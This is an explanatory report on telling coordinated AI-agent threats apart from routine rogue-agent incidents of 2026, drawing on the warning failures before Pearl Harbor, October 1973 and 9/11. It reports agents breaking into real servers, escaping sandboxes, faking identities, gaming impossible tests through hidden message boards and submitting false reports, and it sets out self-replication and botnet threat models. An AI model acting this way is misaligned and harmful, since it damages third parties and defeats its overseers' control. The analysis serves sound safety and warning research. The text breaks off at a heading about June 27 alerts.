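# Telling a coordinated AI threat from routine rogue-agent incidents: how strategic warning could fail and what would improve it

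## Routine rogue-agent incidents and the coordinated threat they could hide

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions, such as browsing websites, running code, filling in forms and sending messages, with little supervision. During 2026 several AI developers and a British government institute disclosed that agents had done things nobody asked them to do, from submitting a web form to breaking into companies' servers. Most of these incidents did little damage. But if they become constant, analysts will have to find the few that belong to a larger threat among a great many minor ones, and could mistake the start of a serious campaign for routine incidents.

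Intelligence services and epidemiologists have dealt with versions of this problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The vocabulary of warning

A rogue agent is an AI agent that exceeds the limits of its task or of human oversight by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an outside attacker told it to take. An agent that robs a bank on a criminal's instructions is not rogue, because someone told it to do so. An agent can be rogue without having any purpose of its own. Endemic activity is a persistent level of rogue-agent incidents that defenders come to expect, as hospitals expect influenza every winter.

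Strategic warning is notice that a serious threat is forming, early enough to change policy or posture, such as a report that agents on many cloud services are quietly building up money and servers. Tactical warning concerns the time, place and means of a particular attack, such as a report that those agents will insert malicious code into a particular software library tonight.

A signal is evidence that bears on the threat in question, and noise is everything else that competes with it or misleads. In November 2026, for example, technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reported in *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* that the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed technology contact's suspicion that "SI", or superintelligence, was behind them. Mullin also said he was 98 percent certain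 that the failures were not cyberattacks. The causes that emerged were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a capacity problem at Microsoft. Anyone watching for coordinated agents that month would have had to sort through these failures and the speculation about them.

An alert is a hit if the threat is real and a false alarm if it isn't. A real threat that draws no alert is a miss. The balance among the three depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the threat is present before anyone considers particular evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst receives 1,000 clusters of incidents in a year and 10 of them belong to a coordinated threat. A screening test catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990. The analyst gets 9 hits, 1 miss and about 50 false alarms, so roughly 85 percent of the alerts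 are wrong even though the test is good. If only one of the 1,000 clusters belonged to a coordinated threat, the same test would produce about 50 false alarms and at most one hit.

### What developers and testers disclosed in 2026

The best-known case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other disclosures from the year include these:

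- Anthropic searched its own test records after that intrusion. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described three incidents, spread over six of 141,006 test runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations. In one run it published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026.
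- The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran hacking exercises 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst sequence an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused.
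- Meta reported a breach in August that UKTN, in *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?*, called "eerily similar" to those at OpenAI and Anthropic.
- OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), relayed an account of how they posed as one of the site's administrators, using an account name in which a Cyrillic letter replaced its Latin twin.
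- OpenAI agents also hacked websites linked to the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission during a long period of testing, as Mint reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.
- On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Its assignment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The site marked the tip as spam.
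- In another Anthropic test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form. When the practice version was unavailable, Mint reported, the model went to the actual website and submitted the real form.
- An Anthropic researcher was using Claude for a statistics project when it obtained an access token from the state of Georgia's public data dashboard and queried voter statistics that normally carry a fee. Nobody had told it to. It retrieved only aggregate counts and never entered the voter registration system, according to the company and state statements in CBS News' *Anthropic AI bot accessed public Georgia voter data, officials say*.

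Hugging Face brings the total to twelve incidents, if AISI's 19 actions count as one. Eleven began in tests or other controlled environments run by a developer or evaluator. The exception is the Georgia incident, though the agent there was working inside the company that built it. That incident was probably not isolated, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* reported that Anthropic had found other workarounds of this kind, some involving federal, state and local government websites.

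AISI wrote that it had "no clear indication" of similar activity outside testing. This deserves only limited weight because testers keep and review transcripts, while most victims have only their own logs. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. Even developers can be slow to find out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the July submission in the Philadelphia case on September 28 and told the police on October 7. As of the spring, developers also had no obligation to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

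None of these disclosures describes a self-sustaining population of agents that copy themselves, pay for their own computing and carry on after someone tries to shut them down. Anthropic stated that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three July cases, and AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the alert. But rogue activity could be endemic without such a population. If new agents kept overstepping their instructions, analysts would have a constant flow of incidents to review, even if each agent stopped when its task ended.

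### Five explanations for a cluster of incidents

Suppose that several incidents arrive close together. The analyst has five explanations to tell apart, and they call for very different responses.

Independent faults are the least alarming explanation for a cluster of incidents. Separate agents go wrong for separate reasons, and the incidents cluster by coincidence, as the November outages appear to have done.

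Common cause means that the agents share an origin, such as the same model, flaw or software release, which makes them act alike without communicating. The four Anthropic breaches involved four different models and hit unrelated organizations over months, so from outside they could easily pass for a campaign. Yet Anthropic traced all four to exercises that one outside partner had built, with internet access left open by mistake, and found that each run involved a single instance of Claude working alone. Incidents that look like independent faults may also share a cause in a model's training. Anthropic described most of the behaviors in its October report, which covered the government-form case, as "persistence": when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

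A person may be directing the agents. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described state-backed and profit-seeking hackers who used swarms of agents to automate their attacks. Agents under human direction are not rogue, but the victim's logs may look the same either way, so the analyst needs evidence of who launched the agents to rule this explanation out.

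Local coordination means agents working together for a limited aim, such as cheating on a test. The agents on the German wiki did this, and so did the much larger group behind the Hugging Face intrusion. In a smaller case, one of AISI's agents left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

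Strategic coordination is agents working together to gain lasting resources, influence or freedom from human control. None of the incidents listed above has been shown to involve it, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task in its own four incidents. Strategic coordination is the explanation analysts most need to catch and have the least experience with. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the summer's events roughly as a warning analyst would, as numbered "indications" of a possible loss of control. An indication is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish which of the five explanations is true.

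The hardest distinction to draw is between local and strategic coordination, because their techniques overlap. Fake identities, reusable accounts and hidden message boards would help a swarm of agents win a benchmark or keep itself running. The two kinds of coordination differ in their aim and how long they last, both of which are hard to determine from logs.

### Whether "rogue" is the right word

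Moody, in Techdirt, calls talk of agents going rogue an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures the real issues. There is a fair case for this view, because the agents in the test breaches were following an instruction to hack something, in environments that people had set up badly. AISI acknowledged that in a number of runs a faulty prompt had given the agent the false impression that no legitimate solution existed. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing online, and that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. Anthropic said in July that its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a model failure.

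Anthropic has since changed its mind about that. Its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript of the booby-trapped package, editing the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. AISI also reported that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

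Bad configuration explains many incidents, but not all. A definition based on authorization still holds despite the objection, because it doesn't depend on motive. The objection is still a useful caution, because "rogue" suggests rebellion, and analysts who expect rebellion will be too quick to see strategic coordination in a cluster of incidents that a configuration error explains.

### How rogue activity could become endemic

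Concern about self-sustaining agents predates the incidents of 2026. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, set out a threat model of "rogue replication" in 2024. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) turned the idea into a story with specific dates, which branches off from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

In Ånestrand's scenario, someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately release copies with cryptocurrency to get started. The copies earn money, rent computing power and multiply. Ånestrand assumes about 100,000 instances by November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 after a stronger model leaks, and 1.7 million by mid-2027. He assumes that 70 percent of the November population pursue income, 20 percent cyberwarfare, 7 percent miscellaneous goals and 3 percent destruction.

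These figures are a scenario's assumptions, and the incidents disclosed by November 2026 show nothing like them. He also uses "rogue" more broadly than the definition above, because many of his agents still follow the instructions of the humans who launched them, which would count as human direction. But the proportions illustrate the analyst's difficulty in finding 3,000 destructive agents (3 percent of 100,000) among 97,000 others, many of which also break the law to support themselves. In the scenario, defenders go after the most harmful agents first, so the ones that survive would presumably be those that hide best.

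An agent could also replicate by a simpler route, without a leaked model. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) looks at agents like those built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, make each such agent distinct, whereas a large model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can take up a terabyte. To reproduce, the agent uses its owner's credentials to rent a server, downloads the framework, copies its text files across and starts the new instance. The copy still has to call a language model that someone else hosts, or find the computing power to run an open one. If many such agents escaped their owners' control, those best at spreading would persist, and edits to their files would act as mutations.

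The essay likens this threat to computer viruses and judges it much less severe than a model copying its own weights. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could each cut an agent off, at least while it depends on ordinary commercial services. They would first have to notice it, though, and an agent that does nothing flagrant looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Like viruses, such agents could also become a permanent nuisance. Police from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

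### Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a far stronger claim in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which appeared on September 12, 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026). He imagined a swarm of agents more capable than the Hugging Face agents and about as likely to act against their developers' intentions. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it with a "persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked machines under common control). He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

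The stated period is March to September 2027. Amodei described what a swarm could do by then and did not give a probability that one would do it.

Security specialists who spoke to Sabin were divided. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of the security firm Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that nobody had shown the steps from concept to reality. Others thought the scale of harm mattered more than the literal wording. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have global effects. Sabin also observed that the agents Amodei was extrapolating from had been in a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

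Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the most practical objection. A traditional botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run because the victims supply the machines, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. If it uses commercial models, the provider can monitor its activity and cut it off; if it uses open ones, somebody has to pay for the hardware. Stolen computing power would loosen that constraint, and Lee's argument doesn't rule out a swarm stealing enough. Still, the need for these resources suggests that analysts might find early evidence of strategic coordination in model providers' usage records and in unexplained demand for computing power, perhaps well before any victim reports an attack.

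## How warning failed at Pearl Harbor, in October 1973 and before 9/11

Usage records and computing bills help with warning only if somebody reads them, works out what they mean and persuades someone else to act. Governments have failed at each of these steps while holding evidence that looked damning afterwards. Scholars of surprise return most often to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973, and al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on September 11, 2001. In these cases, signals went to waste in four different ways:

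- **Swamping:** analysts receive more than they can read or weigh.
- **Masking:** the signal resembles the noise, so even someone who reads it has little reason to single it out.
- **Habituation:** false alarms raise the amount of evidence that people want before they respond to the next alarm.
- **Fragmentation:** several people or organizations each hold a piece, and nobody holds them all.

### Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor

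Japanese carrier aircraft struck the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, and more than 2,400 Americans died. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages, under the code name Magic, for over a year. For two decades, the public debate was mostly between people who blamed incompetent officers and people who suspected that President Roosevelt had let the attack happen. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) argued instead that American officials had plenty of evidence, but it was scattered among agencies and mixed in with a much larger amount of evidence that pointed elsewhere.

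Some of the signals concerned Hawaii directly. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy wrote that a war with Japan could easily begin with a surprise attack on the fleet at Pearl Harbor. He listed bombing from the air as the greatest danger, followed by torpedo planes and then sabotage. Both commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, received copies, according to the first official inquiry, whose findings appear in the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack's *Pearl Harbor Hearings*. Washington warned them again on October 16. On November 24 the Navy told Kimmel that Japan might make a surprise move in any direction, including against the Philippines or Guam. On November 27 the Army told Short that talks with Japan seemed to be over and that hostilities were possible at any moment. In early December, codebreakers learned that Tokyo had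 ordered several of its embassies and consulates to destroy their codes.

History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* summarizes her account, in which other intelligence suggested that the target could be Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered the Americans' guard. Much of this other intelligence was accurate. Japanese forces were moving south, and Japan attacked Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. Reports of the southern movement were noise only in relation to Hawaii, because each one made it easier to suppose that the whole fleet was heading south.

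This is why the relevance of the signals was clear only after the attack. By then an investigator could pull every document that mentioned Hawaii and end up with a short, alarming file, but in November 1941 nobody knew to look for Hawaii.

### One signal and its innocent reading

On September 24, 1941, Tokyo asked its consul general in Honolulu to change his reports on American ships by dividing the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and listing the vessels in each. Such a grid would be very useful to a bomber pilot. Historians call the request the "bomb plot" message. American codebreakers intercepted it in September but read it only in October, because they were busy and the consular code had low priority, according to Tom Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, a history written for the National Security Agency (NSA).

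The request had a sensible innocent reading, because Japanese diplomats collected this sort of information in many places. The Naval History and Heritage Command notes that Tokyo's messages often concerned spying on American ships and aircraft in Panama, Manila and the West Coast as well as in Hawaii. Station HYPO's *Foot Notes* (2018), from a site on naval codebreaking, quotes a defense of ranking such messages low, which held that the Foreign Office had always gathered a vast amount of useless information, including hundreds of reports that were "just trash", and that a sign of action by the Japanese army or navy would have meant far more. A grid might simply have made the consul's reports shorter. Those who did find the request odd presumed it concerned sabotage, which is how the "bomb plot" message got its name, according to Johnson.

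The difficulty is easier to see with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tokyo would have been 90 percent likely to send such a request if it was planning an air attack and 30 percent likely if it was only keeping track of the fleet. The ratio is 3. An analyst who had put the chance of an attack on Hawaii at 2 percent should then have raised it to just under 6 percent, which would still have left the innocent explanation far more likely.

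Even a 6 percent chance of losing a fleet may justify more air patrols. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modeled the weeks before Pearl Harbor, updating the probabilities of different attacks as evidence arrived. They concluded that the results could have been valuable to decision makers even though the probabilities stayed fairly low, because the consequences were so large. An analyst who waits until the hostile explanation becomes the more likely one is therefore using the wrong test, at least when the burden of the precaution is small compared with the disaster.

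The precautions had drawbacks, however. The commanders in Hawaii testified that stronger defensive measures in October 1941 would have meant cutting back or even suspending training, and they didn't think the situation called for that. After the November 27 warning, Short guarded mainly against sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to watch but also easier to bomb.

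Kimmel never saw the bomb plot message. Captain Laurance Safford, who headed the Navy's codebreaking unit, drafted a report bluntly warning him of a possible attack. But according to Johnson, Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the chief of naval war plans, had taken control of the release of intelligence and kept the information in Washington. Even there, few people were in a position to use it, and a small group of readers can be swamped by material that a larger group could handle. Only a few officials saw Magic, and they had a few minutes with each batch and no files to compare it with. Johnson found only one Army intelligence officer, Colonel Rufus Bratton, who seemed to be trying to correlate the various sources on the Far East.

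### Did Pearl Harbor drown in signals or lack them?

Johnson thinks the thesis that noise obscured the warning signals fits 1941. Others doubt there was much signal to find. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, Wohlstetter worked entirely from public documents and finished her book five years before it appeared. Governments began releasing their wartime intercepts in bulk only in 1977.

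Those records shifted attention to the messages nobody had read. The Naval History and Heritage Command points out that the diplomatic traffic contained no Japanese naval or military information, so its actual text would have been of little practical use to Kimmel. Japan sent its operational orders in a naval code that the Americans called JN-25 and did not break until February 1942. Johnson cites later work by Frederick Parker, also of the NSA, which found that the JN-25 messages contained the crucial information on where the carriers were. The historian David Kahn argued in 1991 that the failure was in collecting intelligence, because nothing the Americans could read revealed an attack on Pearl Harbor.

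Japan changed its ships' radio call signs on November 1 and again on December 1, and the Navy's team in Hawaii lost track of the carriers, which had gone silent. Kimmel and his intelligence chief, Edwin Layton, concluded that some were moving south and the rest were at home. This was a fair guess, since the carriers had also gone quiet during Japanese naval movements earlier that year, when they were apparently in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the silence itself carried considerable information and that the Navy misread it. This is a clear case of masking, because the dangerous silence resembled the earlier harmless ones.

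The two accounts conflict less when strategic warning is distinguished from tactical warning. Washington had long known of Japan's ambitions in the Pacific and had spent decades planning for a war, so Small Wars Journal classes Pearl Harbor as a tactical surprise. It classes September 11 the same way, and contrasts both with the Iranian revolution of 1979 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which left policymakers no time to prepare. The critics explain well why nobody could predict where and when Japan would attack, but Wohlstetter is more convincing on why the base in Hawaii was so poorly prepared after a year of general warnings.

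Preconceptions also affected how people interpreted the evidence. A. R. Northridge, in *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, an essay for intelligence officers, blames a faulty American stereotype of Japan more than any shortage or excess of information. Foreign military observers in China had seen Japanese forces perform well, yet many Americans believed that Japanese eyesight was too poor for flying and bombing. As evidence that the danger was visible, Northridge describes a professor with no access to secrets who predicted on December 5 that Japan would attack, probably that weekend, with a diversionary raid on Hawaii. This is weak evidence, because nobody collects the predictions that turned out wrong. Northridge is more convincing when he argues that readers start with a theory of the adversary and use it to decide which reports are noise.

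### October 1973

Israel had much better evidence in 1973 than the United States had in 1941, and a more explicit theory for dismissing it. The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the conception". It came from good sources and was true for a time. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided on a limited war to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal. His army would fight under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, so he no longer needed the bombers.

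In April 1973 several reports pointed to an attack the following month. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously and ordered higher readiness, which lasted into August and cost millions of dollars. No attack came, which strengthened Zeira's standing, and anyone who wanted to mobilize in the autumn would have to explain why this time was different. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat ever meant to attack in May. If he planned to and then postponed, the apparent false alarm was a sound warning.

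Meanwhile Egypt kept holding exercises, calling up and releasing reservists some twenty times in 1973 and repeatedly practicing water crossings. When another large exercise began on October 1, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that it was a cover for war. His superior did not forward them. Syrian forces were massing too, but intelligence officers thought Syria feared another attack after Israel shot down about a dozen of its aircraft on September 13. Then, on October 4 and 5, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of both countries. Israeli military intelligence had no good explanation for this and still rated war as unlikely. An Egyptian source told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that war would start the next day, and the warning reached Israeli leaders less than twelve hours before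 the attack.

Some of this discounting was rational. If an exercise looks the same whether or not it covers an attack, an analyst learns almost nothing from seeing one, and after twenty harmless exercises has good reason not to panic at the twenty-first. The mistake was to also discount evidence that had not accompanied the earlier exercises, such as the hurried departure of Soviet families. Habituation is harmful when people consider whether the general situation looks familiar and stop checking which details are new.

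Egypt had also deliberately made its preparations look routine. On October 4 it announced that it was sending some reservists home. Soldiers went without helmets and fished and swam along the canal, and most Egyptian troops learned only on the day of the attack that they were not on an exercise. Japan had relied mainly on concealment in 1941, sending its fleet across an empty stretch of the North Pacific. Egypt could not hide an army on the bank of a canal, so it gave Israeli observers a harmless explanation for what they saw. This kind of deception works best against an observer who already has a baseline, because the deceiver can see roughly what the observer considers normal and stay within it.

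### The summer of 2001

Before September 11 the American government had a lot of warning that al-Qaeda was planning something big. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry that reported in 2004, described a surge of threat reports in the spring and summer of 2001. The CIA director, George Tenet, told it that "the system was blinking red". Most reports that gave a location pointed overseas, to places such as Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Italy, and American embassies and forces abroad went on alert. The reporting peaked around the start of July, and then nothing happened. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, wondered whether Osama bin Laden was just studying American reactions. On August 6 the president received a briefing titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", but the commission found that the domestic agencies never mobilized in response to the threat.

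More specific pieces lay in separate places:

- The CIA had tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa. It later learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Officials put the two men on a watchlist only in late August 2001.
- An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote in July 2001 that bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. His memo went to headquarters and to the New York office, and neither acted on it before the attacks.
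- FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui in August, after his behavior at a flight school aroused suspicion. Headquarters did not believe they had enough evidence for a warrant to search his computer.

Rules and habits that separated intelligence work from criminal investigation made officials hesitant to share information, sometimes because they misunderstood the rules. The 9/11 Commission identified failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Among the management failures, it stressed that nobody was in charge of the whole case and able to draw on information from across the government.

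Pooling these pieces might not have revealed the plot. None of them gave a date or a target, and the FBI had about 70 other investigations it considered related to bin Laden. But pooling could have given investigators a lead. An earlier and more urgent search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon, might have found them through ordinary police work. Keeping the pieces apart did harm partly because each office couldn't see how valuable its own piece was.

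### Why the remedies conflict

Each of the four mechanisms has an obvious remedy, and most of the remedies make one of the other problems worse.

| Mechanism | Obvious remedy | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Swamping | Filter the material more strictly | A filter built around past threats discards an unfamiliar one |
| Masking | Collect the details that would set a hostile case apart | Analysts have still more to read |
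| Habituation | Demand more evidence before raising an alarm | More real threats pass without an alert |
| Fragmentation | Share everything widely | Readers drown, and leaks expose sources |

The last of these conflicts arose in 1941. Johnson recounts that Germany warned Japan that spring that its diplomatic messages were not secure. Japan apparently ignored the warning, but officials in Washington feared losing their best source and restricted the distribution of Magic, so Kimmel received only vague summaries. They had weighed the risk of a leak against the risk of leaving a commander uninformed, and their choice was defensible before the December 7 attack.

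Richard Betts, an American political scientist, generalized from this sort of difficulty in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable. He held that the major failures come primarily from the psychology of leaders, who often reject correct estimates, and much less from analysts who miss relevant data. Since analysis and decision influence each other all along, a failure of intelligence can't be separated from a failure of policy. He also reviewed the usual proposals, including worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, merging agencies, and rewards and penalties for analysts. He concluded that leaders are too busy for some of them and that others create new problems while solving old ones. Planning for the worst case every time would mean a 1973-style alert every few months, and people soon ignore a devil's advocate who objects to every estimate.

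The CIA's review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, divides people into those who believe the right reforms could make intelligence nearly perfect and those who, like Betts, doubt that any reform can prevent failure. Someone who agrees with Betts can still want reform, because it may make surprises less frequent. But his argument implies that some effort should also go into surviving the attacks that still happen.

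Thomas Schelling, the strategist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, also attributed much of the problem to failures outside analysis. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he wrote that surprise includes contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, procrastination, and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He added that people fail to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion ...".

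### Dahl's case for precise warning

Betts and Wohlstetter drew mainly on failures, which makes it hard to tell what caused them. Ignored warnings can be found before every disaster, but also when no disaster followed. Erik Dahl (2013), in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compared failures with cases in which intelligence helped stop an attack. He rejects the usual complaints, which START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure and his unique map improvement* lists as a failure to connect the dots, a lack of imagination and a lack of long-range, big-picture intelligence. He argues that success depends on precise, tactical intelligence and on decision makers who are willing to listen and act. His account conflicts with parts of the 9/11 Commission's report.

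The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is one of his cases. By spring, the codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of JN-25 and saw that Japan was preparing to attack a place it called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, so they had the garrison there radio that it was short of fresh water, and soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who now commanded the Pacific Fleet, trusted the result and placed his carriers accordingly, and they sank four Japanese carriers. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor six months earlier, the navy had received only general warnings, and the fleet's commander did not expect an air raid.

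Midway supports Dahl, but it doesn't show that broad warning is unimportant. Nimitz was probably willing to listen partly because of Pearl Harbor, and a country can't count on a recent catastrophe to make its leaders attentive. Getting precise intelligence also depends on assigning the best people to the right targets, which takes a broad judgment of which threats matter. Strategic warning is partly meant to provide that judgment. Layton complained that before the war the Navy had moved its Hawaii codebreakers from JN-25 to another code, which never produced anything useful. Johnson reports the view that they might otherwise have broken JN-25 in time.

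### What carries over to AI agents

Evidence about AI agents is fragmented in almost the same way. An agent's developer may hold its transcripts, a hosting company its server logs and the victim a puzzling database entry. Claude's false homicide tip reached the Philadelphia website more than two months before Anthropic discovered it. Anthropic's search through its test records suggests that analysts could also be swamped with material. Software can now do much of the reading that fell to Colonel Bratton, but it will tend to find what its designers told it to look for.

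The belief that rogue agents only ever go too far in pursuing the task they were given is a plausible counterpart to the Israeli conception. It fits what investigators have established about the incidents of 2026 and may well be correct, but Zeira's assumption also fit the evidence until late 1972. To avoid explaining away contrary evidence when it appears, analysts who hold such a belief could write down in advance what would change their minds, such as agents continuing to gather money and servers after their task has ended.

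Egypt's planners designed its routine knowing what Israel was watching. A threat from AI agents might be masked without anyone intending to deceive, because defenders who shut down the conspicuous agents would leave behind those that happen to look ordinary. A human attacker, or a sufficiently capable group of agents, could also do what Sadat did and time its moves to coincide with a wave of harmless incidents.

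The largest difference between these cases and a possible AI threat is that officials in 1941, 1973 and 2001 knew who their adversary was and had some idea of what it wanted. Japan and the United States were visibly approaching war, Egypt had fought Israel several times, and bin Laden had publicly declared war on Americans. Officials mainly didn't know when, where and how the attack would come. An analyst looking at a cluster of AI incidents doesn't know whether an adversary exists. She can't study a government's aims or watch for an embassy burning its codes before a war. Nor has anyone observed how often agents coordinate strategically, so she has no base rate. She should therefore draw a weaker conclusion than evidence of the same quality would have justified about Japan. Historical cases can mislead on this point, because governments hold large inquiries into warnings they wrongly ignored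 and seldom investigate those they were right to ignore.

Dahl's recommendation depends on precise evidence, which may be easier to get about AI agents than it was for any of these governments to get about their attackers. A developer can read what its agents wrote and re-run them from the middle of an incident, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But the Japanese fleet took eleven days to reach Hawaii, while a group of agents might do serious damage within minutes of its first unmistakable move. A precise warning would then arrive too late for people to meet and decide how to respond. Someone would have to decide in advance who may cut off the agents' access and on what evidence, and only strategic warning comes early enough to prompt that decision.

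## The alerts that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

On June 27, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about agents in a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. Another team had noticed similar behavior a month earlier, and responders found worse behavior in early July.

Most of what is known about the case comes from two documents published on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to late July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concentrates on July 7 to 13. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and its assignment did not include checking the report's claims. The account of who saw which alert therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's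 own statements.

### The test and the message board

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safety filters it uses in its products. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet or to other agents. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

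The test includes 198 exercises that no model has ever solved, and some are probably impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for another way to get a passing mark. The unsolved exercises make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another.

The agents had started leaving each other messages before the test began. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions in this way.

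### Late May: a team notices an escape

By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whether it told anyone else. Metz and Stone wrote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company "knew" in late May, but OpenAI has established only that some of its employees knew.

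Those employees could easily have seen the escape as ordinary cheating, since models often look for shortcuts and developers fix the loopholes as they find them. An OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that "we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

Knowing what agents did once they were online might have changed the team's judgment. On the same day, in unrelated research, agents found login tokens that six Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to create material on the site. It isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI saw this at the time or investigators reconstructed it later. OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the July intrusion.

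### June 27: the on-call staff let the test run

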